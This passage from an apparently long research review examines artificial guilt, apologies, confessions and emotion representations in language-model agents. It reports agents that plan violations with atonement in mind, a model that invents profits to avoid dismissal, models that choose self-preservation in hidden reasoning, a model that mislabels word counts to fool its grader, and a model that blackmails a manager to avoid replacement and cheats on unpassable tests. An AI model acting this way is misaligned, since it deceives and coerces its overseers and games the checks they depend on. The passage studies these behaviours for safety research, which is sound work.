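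Without memory, the sentence disappears after about three turns, and an agent might then go back to the grid. An agent that paused only while the sentence was visible could tap on turns 4, 8 and 12, which makes 12 violations for the group. A temporary pause could therefore explain most of the drop from 36. The actual averages of 8.2 and 6.9 are lower still, so the agents probably either stayed away longer or decided they had enough power.

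Mohammadi and Yavari also switched off the system's two halves, guilt and satisfaction, separately. In the scarce condition, Gemini's violations rose from 8.2 to 33.1 without guilt, nearly as many as with no system at all, but only to 8.8 without satisfaction.

With Qwen agents that started with 30 units, by contrast, satisfaction alone reduced violations from 19.7 to 4.3, and adding guilt reduced them only slightly further, to 3.6. Satisfaction may have worked by keeping agents away from the grid, since they gain it just by being at the discussion table and can't tap the grid from there.

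The claim that cooperative behaviour rose by over 1,000% is much weaker than it sounds, because the "prosocial score" mostly counts messages, including any threats. Gemini's score in the scarce condition rose from 0.2 to 10.94, which is the sum of 10.90 messages per run and 0.04 power transfers per agent per turn. Transfers hardly affect the score because it adds their rate to a count of messages. Transfers rose from none to 2.3 per run for Gemini and to 0.6 for Qwen.

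### Are instructions enough?

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that their system outperforms simple instructions. Their main example is Qwen in the scarce condition, which averaged 20.8 violations with instructions, 6.9 with the guilt system and 3.9 with memory added. But the guilt system without memory clearly did better in only this one of the six comparisons. With 15 units, Qwen averaged the same number of violations with instructions as with the guilt system. With 30 units, instructions did better for both models, and for Gemini the difference (2.7 violations against 4.8) is probably too large to be due to chance.

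Instructions also led to more power transfers than the guilt system in all six comparisons. Qwen agents that started with 30 units made 19.4 transfers per run with instructions and 1.0 with the guilt system. The instructions tell agents from the start that giving or receiving power feels satisfying, so they can seek out that feeling. Under the guilt system, agents learn this only after a transfer.

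The evidence for moral memory is stronger. The version with memory had fewer violations than the instruction version in five of the six comparisons, and in three of these (Gemini with 10 or 15 units and Qwen with 10) the gap was large compared with the variation between runs. But memory adds both a lasting record of what the agent did and a feeling about it, and either could be responsible for the reduction.

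In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked language models to play a person facing a moral choice, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Before choosing, the model read about something good, neutral or bad that the person had done in an unrelated situation, and this history changed the model's choices. Among people, someone who has done wrong may try to compensate for it or carry on in the same way, and someone who has done good may feel entitled to be selfish. So a factual note about tapping the grid could change an agent's next decision even if the note didn't mention guilt, and the change might not always be for the better.

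An experimenter could test whether guilt matters by giving some agents a neutral sentence after each violation, such as "You tapped the forbidden grid on turn 4", and giving others the same fact with guilt added. If both groups behaved equally well, any improvement would come from the reminder rather than the guilt. A third group could read the guilt sentence at random times, to show whether it has to follow a violation to have an effect. Comparing the guilt system with Mohammadi and Yavari's instructions doesn't settle whether guilt matters, because the instructions also differ in timing, position in the prompt and whether they keep track of what the agent has done.

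The instructions are also a weak baseline. The basic prompt already tells the agent to stay away from the grid, without much success, and the instructions add only a prediction that it will feel guilty if it goes there. A firmer rule, or a request to check each plan for harm to people, might have worked better.

### "Sin now, atone later"

Mohammadi and Yavari noticed that agents given only instructions often planned to make up for a violation before committing it. One Gemini agent decided to tap the grid despite the guilt this would cause, then go to the discussion table and give away power to relieve the guilt. A Qwen agent planned to use its extra power to help others later. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality", because the agent treats guilt as something it can accept in exchange for what it gains from the violation.

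The candy story shows how this can undo the deterrent. Suppose stealing Mary's candy is worth 5 to Max, and he expects guilt of 7, so he doesn't take it. Then he realises that an apology would remove 4 of the guilt, with a downside of only 1. Stealing and apologising is now worth 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, so he takes the candy. The 2012 version of the value-based model similarly allows for later repair.

Mohammadi and Yavari argue that when guilt arrives only after the act, it is a real consequence of the violation, and the agent can't plan its atonement in advance. This is plausible for the first violation, when the agent can't yet include guilt in its plan. After that, the agent has seen what follows a violation, and with moral memory it also has a written record, so it could plan later apologies in advance.

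The paper reports that agents with the guilt system never planned to atone, but it supports this with selected excerpts and doesn't count how often such planning occurred in either condition. Such planning also can't fully explain the difference in violations. Gemini agents with instructions planned to atone too, yet they tapped the grid about as often as those with the guilt system in the scarce condition (8.5 and 8.2 times), and less often when they started with 30 units. Knowing about guilt in advance can deter an agent as well as give it an excuse.

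*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) provides some evidence that a known penalty can backfire. In one set of tests, an employee pressured an AI agent in nine ways, such as by claiming that a request was urgent. Under all nine kinds of pressure, the model Kimi K2.5 followed the rule less often when breaking it carried a small fine than when there was no fine. When the employee claimed urgency, the model followed the rule 71% of the time without a fine and 39% with one. Perhaps a small fine makes a rule look like something one can pay to break. But this is one model in one set of tests, and a monetary fine may not work like a prediction of guilt.

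### Who receives the apology?

After tapping the grid, agents with the guilt system apologised, invited the others to talk and sometimes gave power away. Mohammadi and Yavari write that the agents discovered these forms of repair without explicit instruction. The guilt sentence doesn't mention apologies or transfers, but it does supply an impulse to rectify the mistake, so the agents only had to work out how. *From Apology to Action* (2026) points out that language models also apologise without an added guilt system.

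The agents also tried to make amends by offering power to each other, rather than to the hospitals and homes that lose it when agents tap the grid. One Gemini agent, Gamma, reasoned that transferring power to another agent, Alpha, could compensate for the harm Gamma had caused. The transfer failed because the agents weren't at the discussion table, but even a successful transfer would not have returned any electricity to patients.

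Agents compensate each other rather than the people who lost power partly because the designers gave them no action that returns power to the grid. The guilt system's number and sentence also leave out who was harmed, which the emotion records of the 2013 model include. Adding "to the people who lost power" to the sentence, along with an action for giving power back, would allow a much better test of repair. If agents still preferred to compensate each other, their guilt would be doing little for the victims.

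### Newer models and similar systems

Mohammadi and Yavari's study is a preprint with ten runs for each combination of model, condition and system. They report 570 runs in total, but their tables imply 630. Both models they used with the guilt system are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a replication.

Somewhat newer models still choose harmful actions under threat. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage a company's accounts and told them they would be dismissed after repeated losses. All four reported profitable years correctly. In the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a profit in four of five runs. A simple warning in the prompt had a limited effect.

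Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 short scenarios and asked for both an "inner thought" and a thought to show users. GPT-5-Chat chose to preserve itself at others' expense in 93% of its inner thoughts and 1% of the thoughts it wrote for users. Asking for both may suggest to the model that they should differ, so these figures don't show what it would do in practice. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in 3% of its inner thoughts, so models still differ greatly. None of these tests included a guilt signal.

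Several systems from 2026 give language-model agents lasting emotional states, but they address different problems. *Gubernaut* (2026) uses a controller outside the model to track arousal and similar quantities and send the model instructions for regulating its replies. The controller responds to repetition and to the intensity and tone of incoming messages, so an agent's own wrongdoing wouldn't register unless somebody complained about it. *PsychoAgent* (2026) is closer to moral memory, because it stores factual and emotional memories separately and gives both to the decision-making model. A language model proposes how the emotional state should change, whereas Mohammadi and Yavari's program always adds 10. This design could respond to wrongs that nobody listed in advance, but it would depend on the model's judgement of what counts as wrong.

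Giving agents more realistic emotions doesn't necessarily make them behave better. *Sentipolis* (2026) describes agents for social simulations whose emotions fade over time and affect their memories. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, the agents behaved less consistently from one meeting to the next, but each reduced version scored higher on following social rules than the full one. Another language model did the scoring, and the system wasn't designed around guilt, so the result only suggests that emotional realism and good conduct can conflict.

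*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), an unfinished working paper, is the most direct challenge to the idea of a guilt signal in the form of a sentence. In a simulation based on a real court case, the model Gemma 3 12B trades silver for a bank, and a trader at another bank repeatedly asks for help in manipulating the price. The agent traded in the requested direction 5% of the time when the requests were neutral, and 33% of the time when the other trader added blame, for instance by saying that both banks were losing money and that the agent was the one who had to change that. The wording clearly affected the agent's trades, though they don't prove that it meant to collude.

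Margolin then recorded the model's internal activity while it read texts that evoked blame or loss, and added this activity to the model throughout new runs. With these states added, the agent refused all 60 requests, the opposite of the effect the words had. However, when Margolin added various emotional states at one particularly direct request, the agent complied in 37 of 40 replies, compared with 1 of 10 without them. The effect of an internal state therefore seems to depend heavily on when it occurs.

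The messages blamed the agent for letting a partner down, which it could avoid by joining the scheme, whereas the guilt in DECIDE-SIM was about harming people, and the agent could avoid further guilt by staying away from the grid. A designer who adds a general sentence about guilt to an agent's prompt can't assume that the agent will apply it to the wrongdoing the designer had in mind. If another agent had blamed Gamma for not bringing in enough power, Gamma might have gone back to the grid because of the same sentence.

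Researchers can also check whether such a sentence affects a model's internal representations of emotion concepts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Margolin cites the paper as showing that strengthening or weakening them changes how often a model cheats. Mohammadi and Yavari looked only at what their agents wrote and did. If the guilt sentence activates a representation of guilt and a neutral reminder doesn't, researchers could suppress that representation and see whether the agents return to the grid.

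## Do language models judge their own past actions, and do their apologies predict what they do?

In DECIDE-SIM, a program detected each violation and added a sentence about guilt to the agent's prompt. A language model can judge a past action without such a program if a prompt describes the action. An apology is some evidence that the model has judged the action to be wrong, but it can be mere politeness. The model's next choice shows whether its behaviour also changes.

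Ufeoshi and colleagues examined both responses in *From Apology to Action*. Between August and October 2026, they collected 8,640 records of a prisoner's dilemma from the commercial language models Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A game that starts after the first move

Each record pairs two copies of the same model. Option A means defecting and Option B means cooperating. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better. A copy exploits its partner if it defects while the partner cooperates.

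| What happened in the last round | Model's penalty | Partner's penalty | Who has a reason to apologise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | Nobody |
| The partner exploited the model | 10 | 0 | The partner |
| The model exploited its partner | 0 | 10 | The model |
| Both defected | 6 | 6 | Both |

In a "mild" version, mutual defection brings a penalty of 8. In a "harsh" version it also brings 8, and mutual cooperation brings 5.

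The models never play this last round. Each record has three steps:

1. A prompt tells each copy how the last round went, for instance that it chose A, its partner chose B, and the penalties were 0 and 10.
2. Each copy decides whether to apologise. If it does, it writes a message of up to 30 words. It also picks a reason for its decision from a list that includes remorse, repairing trust, future strategic benefit and having no responsibility.
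3. Each copy sees what the other decided and wrote, then chooses A or B. The record ends there.

In 7,680 records, the prompt also describes one earlier round and who apologised after it. Another 480 leave this out, and in the remaining 480 the copies can pay each other compensation.

### Who apologised to whom

A model that judges its own actions should apologise much more often after exploiting its partner than after its partner exploits it, whereas a model that apologises whenever something bad happens should apologise equally often in both cases.

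When the prompt described an earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited. The difference was 97 points for Gemini and only 14 for Claude. Mistral apologised 11 points more often as the victim than as the exploiter. When the prompt left out the earlier round, Claude's difference grew to 37 points, and Mistral apologised every time in both roles.

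GPT-5.5 and Gemini also apologised almost every time after mutual defection and rarely after mutual cooperation. The 2013 model's rule for self-reproach would produce this pattern if defecting violated one of the agent's values. However, the task is easy because the prompt states who chose what and who suffered for it, whereas Mao and Gratch's program has to work out responsibility from incomplete evidence.

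Mistral's messages suggest that its odd pattern may come from regret about cooperating. In two of the exchanges that Ufeoshi and colleagues print, once as the victim and once as the exploiter, Mistral sent the same sentence, which began "I regret my choice". A victim could regret cooperating because it lost 10 points by doing so. The BIGRE logic would class this as regret, which concerns an agent's goals, rather than guilt, which concerns its ideals. An agent that regrets cooperating would probably defect next time, as Mistral usually did. But the sentence may also be a stock phrase that Mistral uses whenever a prompt mentions apologies.

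Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, though only in the harsh version when apologies were free. It may have misunderstood the options. In the compensation experiment, after a round with equal penalties, Claude wrote that both players had "played safe" and proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA", which means both would defect. In the harsh version, this would have raised each penalty from 5 to 8.

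Claude apologised much more often if its partner had also apologised in the earlier round. After exploiting its partner, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both copies had apologised earlier, and in 23% if only Claude had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%. The partner's earlier apology doesn't change what Claude has just done to it, so these apologies depend on more than a judgement of the action. Claude may be treating apologies as something to exchange, like the agents with social guilt in the evolutionary models, which feel guilty only towards partners that cooperate or show guilt too.

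### What the models did next

The table shows how often Claude and Mistral cooperated in their next choice, with and without an apology.

| What had happened | Model | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model exploited its partner | Claude | 73% | 41% |
| Both defected | Claude | 79% | 51% |
| The partner exploited the model | Claude | 48% | 68% |
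| Both defected | Mistral | 49% | 94% |

When Claude had defected, an apology was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate next. After mutual defection, Mistral almost always cooperated when it didn't apologise and was less likely to cooperate when it did. To predict anything from a language model's apology, a reader would therefore need to know which model wrote it and what had happened just before.

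GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so consistently after defecting that there are almost no trials without an apology for comparison. After exploiting their partner and apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated in 96% of trials and Gemini in 99%. The partner, a copy of the same model, cooperated less often after the apology, in 66% of trials with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini.

The models' stated reasons don't predict their behaviour either. When the prompt described an earlier round and a model said it was apologising to repair trust after exploiting its partner, both copies of Claude cooperated next in about 74% of trials. With Mistral, both copies cooperated in 23% and both defected in 49%.

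Some messages contradict the model's next choice. In one record, Claude proposed that both choose B, then chose A while its partner chose B, which looks like a broken promise. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation and then defected, so it did what it had proposed but had mislabelled the options, apparently because it misread the penalties. Ufeoshi and colleagues print these exchanges as illustrations, so the exchanges don't show how common either problem is. An experimenter could separate broken promises from misreadings by first asking each model which pair of choices gives the lowest total penalty, then analysing only the trials in which it answers correctly.

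### Apologies with compensation

People tend to see an apology as more sincere if the person making it gives something up. In the compensation experiment, a copy that apologised could therefore take over some of its partner's penalty points. After exploiting its partner, a copy could take over 5 points, leaving each with a penalty of 5.

| After exploiting its partner | Paid compensation | Average payment | Both cooperated next, if it paid |
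|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 trials | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini | 8 of 30 trials | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude | 14 of 30 trials | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral | 30 of 30 trials | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Gemini provides the best evidence that compensation might persuade a partner. It cooperated in all 30 trials, whether or not it had paid. Its partner cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though Gemini may have paid in situations where its partner would have cooperated anyway.

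With Claude, by contrast, both copies cooperated more often when it apologised without paying (9 of 16 trials) than when it paid (3 of 14). With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Claude's payments helped.

Mistral paid in every trial and then cooperated in 18 of 30, while its partner cooperated in only one. Including the trials with the roles reversed, a Mistral copy that had just been the victim defected in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 2 of 60 for GPT-5.5.

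The models lost little by paying. The adjusted penalties appeared in the next prompt but didn't affect any later score. Mistral also paid an average of 2 points after mutual defection, when its partner, another copy of Mistral, had the same reason to pay. If both copies pay 2 points, the payments cancel out and neither loses anything.

The rules also explain why no model paid compensation to a partner that had exploited it, which could otherwise look like good judgement. The program capped each payment at the partner's own penalty, which was zero in these trials. Mistral apologised and chose to compensate in all 30 of them, but the program recorded a payment of zero each time. By contrast, the models were free to pay after mutual cooperation, and none did.

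Offering the option to pay may have changed how often Claude apologised. The reported figures imply that, after exploiting its partner, Claude apologised in 17 of 30 trials when it couldn't pay and in all 30 when it could. If so, adding a few lines to the prompt affected how often Claude apologised more than its role as exploiter or victim did.

### Assigned actions, chosen apologies

The models in these experiments apologised for choices they had not made, after the prompt told them "You chose Option A". This matters less for a language model than it would for a person, because a model often learns about its own earlier actions by reading a record of them. But some models might rarely exploit a partner of their own accord, and for them the experiment shows how they respond to a history that is out of character. The agents in DECIDE-SIM, by contrast, had chosen to tap the power grid themselves.

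The models also chose whether to apologise, so something else could have caused both the apology and the next choice. For Claude, whose behaviour depended on the earlier round, that round could be the common cause. Suppose that Claude apologises in 70% of trials after a friendly earlier round and 23% after an unfriendly one, and that, whether or not it apologises, it cooperates in 80% of trials after a friendly round and 35% after an unfriendly one. If both kinds of round are equally common, Claude will cooperate in 69% of trials with an apology and 48% of those without, even though the apology has no effect.

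This can't fully explain Claude's actual figures of 73% and 41%, because the difference was in the same direction when the prompt described no earlier round. But there were only 30 such trials for each outcome, and the three versions of the penalties could also have influenced both decisions.

A better test would be easy to run with this design because the second choice uses a separate prompt, which tells the model whether it apologised. An experimenter could report an apology in a random half of the trials, whatever the model had decided. If Claude still cooperated more often in that half, the apology itself would be affecting its choice.

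Randomising the apologies wouldn't reveal the motive behind a real one, though. The models picked a reason from a list that included "remorse", and did so only after deciding whether to apologise. A model that picked "remorse" gave an explanation that fit its decision, but the experiment didn't test whether that explanation was true.

### How remorse affects the judgement of an action

Models also take remorse into account when they judge somebody else. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang added emotions to moral dilemmas and found that remorse, unlike most of the other negative emotions, raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an action was. In one dilemma, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and the altered version begins with "Feeling remorse".

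For behaviour that most people agree about, remorse raised the rating by 1.79 points on the seven-point scale for Qwen3-30B and by 0.76 for Llama 3.3 70B. This effect was large enough to change the overall result for some models. In the main set of dilemmas, negative emotions raised Qwen3-30B's ratings by 0.15 on average, but lowered them by 0.38 when remorse was excluded. The positive emotions also had exceptions, including relief, which often lowered the ratings, perhaps because a relieved narrator seems to have expected trouble, and pride, which lowered them for most models.

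The effect of remorse was weaker when the narrator claimed to deserve something unreasonable, such as a dinner from a boyfriend she had cheated on. Most models hardly changed their ratings of such claims or lowered them slightly when the narrator showed remorse, though GPT-OSS-20B rated them 1.70 points higher.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't respond to emotions as systematically as the models do. This doesn't apply to remorse, which raised the ratings of all four people in the comparison. But those four people rated only 100 situations, and about 17 of these involved remorse if the six negative emotions were evenly spread.

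The size of the models' response is also uncertain, because the prompt showed them the original and both altered versions together and told them to consider how much the added emotions changed the acceptability. A model following this instruction will look for a difference that it might not have found if it had read only the version with remorse.

A buyer who feels remorse still buys the same puppy, but her remorse suggests that she knows something is wrong with her choice and may choose differently next time. That is a reason to think better of her. In terms of Cushman's experiments, it therefore makes more sense for remorse to reduce blame than to reduce wrongness, but a rating of acceptability mixes the two.

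In the 2013 model, Mary's reproach doesn't depend on whether Max is sorry. A designer who wants her to be able to forgive him could make his remorse reduce her reproach, but the apology experiments show that this could make her more lenient towards an agent that is more likely to defect again. After rounds in which both players had defected, Mistral defected again in about half of the cases where it apologised and in only 6% of the cases where it didn't. Mary's reproach should probably depend more on what the other agent does after apologising than on the apology.

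### Reporting violations without any emotion

A model can also assess its own action without expressing an emotion about it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report its own violations. After the model answers, a further message can ask it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have followed, checks whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.

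In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence. OpenAI interprets such labels as an attempt to trick the program that grades the answer. In its confession, the model reports that it didn't follow the word counts.

During training, the model gets one reward for its answer and a separate one based only on how honest and complete its confession is. If the model admits to cheating, its reward for the answer stays the same and its reward for the confession rises. Without this separation, the model could learn to hide violations, because admitting them would lower its total reward.

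OpenAI tested the method by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes in its answers, so its answers got worse while their grades improved. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth about a violation is usually easier than inventing a consistent false account.

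In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all answers, not of violations. The share of violations that went unreported would then be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the tests, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. OpenAI attributes nearly all of the failures to confess to confusion, for instance over an ambiguous instruction. It also describes the work as a limited-scale proof of concept.

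A confession is a post-execution appraisal without the emotion that would follow. Like Max, the model identifies what it violated, but it then only reports the violation. It judges its actions against instructions and policies rather than values like Max's. If those instructions and policies allowed something harmful, the model could do it and truthfully report that it had complied.

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A designer could make confessions inform later decisions by adding the latest one to the model's next prompt. This would avoid one weakness of DECIDE-SIM, whose program detects only the one violation its designers specified. But if the designer then trained the model on how well its later actions turned out, it might learn that confessing leads to repairs that lower its score, and start to leave violations out. The same problem would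 affect any artificial guilt that depends on the agent reporting its own wrongdoing.

### Guilt inside the model

Apologies and confessions are text, so they don't show what happens inside a model when it reads that it has harmed someone. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "remorseful", "ashamed" and "proud".

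To find the pattern of internal activity for an emotion, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who feel it, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activity over these stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

The pattern for "guilty" makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". Sofroniew and colleagues also checked the patterns on messages that suggest an emotion indirectly. In their example for guilt, the guilt belongs to a user who went to a party and forgot his mother's birthday. The model seems to use the same patterns for users, fictional characters and itself, so an active "guilty" pattern doesn't by itself show that the model is assessing its own conduct.

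Some of these patterns affect what the model does. In one test, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it is about to be replaced and that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. When the researchers added a small amount of the "desperate" pattern to the model's internal activity, it blackmailed him in 72% of runs, and when they added the "calm" pattern, it never did. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" pattern and about 70% when they strongly increased it. The added desperation sometimes didn't show in what the model wrote, so such a pattern may be influencing the model even when its text is calm.

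In the result closest to guilt, the model blackmailed the manager more often and expressed fewer moral reservations when the researchers reduced its nervousness. This fits the idea that an unpleasant emotion can hold an agent back, but here the emotion comes before the harmful act, like the expected self-reproach in Max's forecast.

In their experiments on blackmail and cheating, Sofroniew and colleagues changed an emotion pattern throughout the test and measured whether the model did something harmful. They haven't shown that a guilt-like pattern after a harmful act changes the next act. To test this, they would have to change the "guilty" pattern only after the model had harmed someone, then measure whether it made amends or did harm again.

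Such an experiment would also need to show that guilt in particular makes the difference. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that adding patterns associated with six emotions to another model, Qwen3-32B, changed how much it transferred to others in scenarios about trust, and that larger additions had larger effects. But the patterns overlap, and the study doesn't attribute the effects to any one emotion. If adding "guilty" made a model more generous, a researcher would have to check that adding the same amount of "sad" didn't have the same effect.

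Guilt inside a model would also be unlikely to last as the ethical adaptor's running total does. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, and found no lasting emotional state. When the model's dishonest solution passed the tests, for example, its "desperate" pattern weakened, partly returned while the model checked the result, and then weakened again. A model can still use earlier text, however, and a description of what it did could reactivate a pattern.

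In the apology experiments, the model writes its apology in response to one prompt and makes its next choice in response to another. Its internal activity while apologizing doesn't carry over to the second prompt, so only text can link the two. If guilt plays a part in Claude's return to cooperation, it has to arise again as Claude reads the second prompt, and researchers would have to measure it then.
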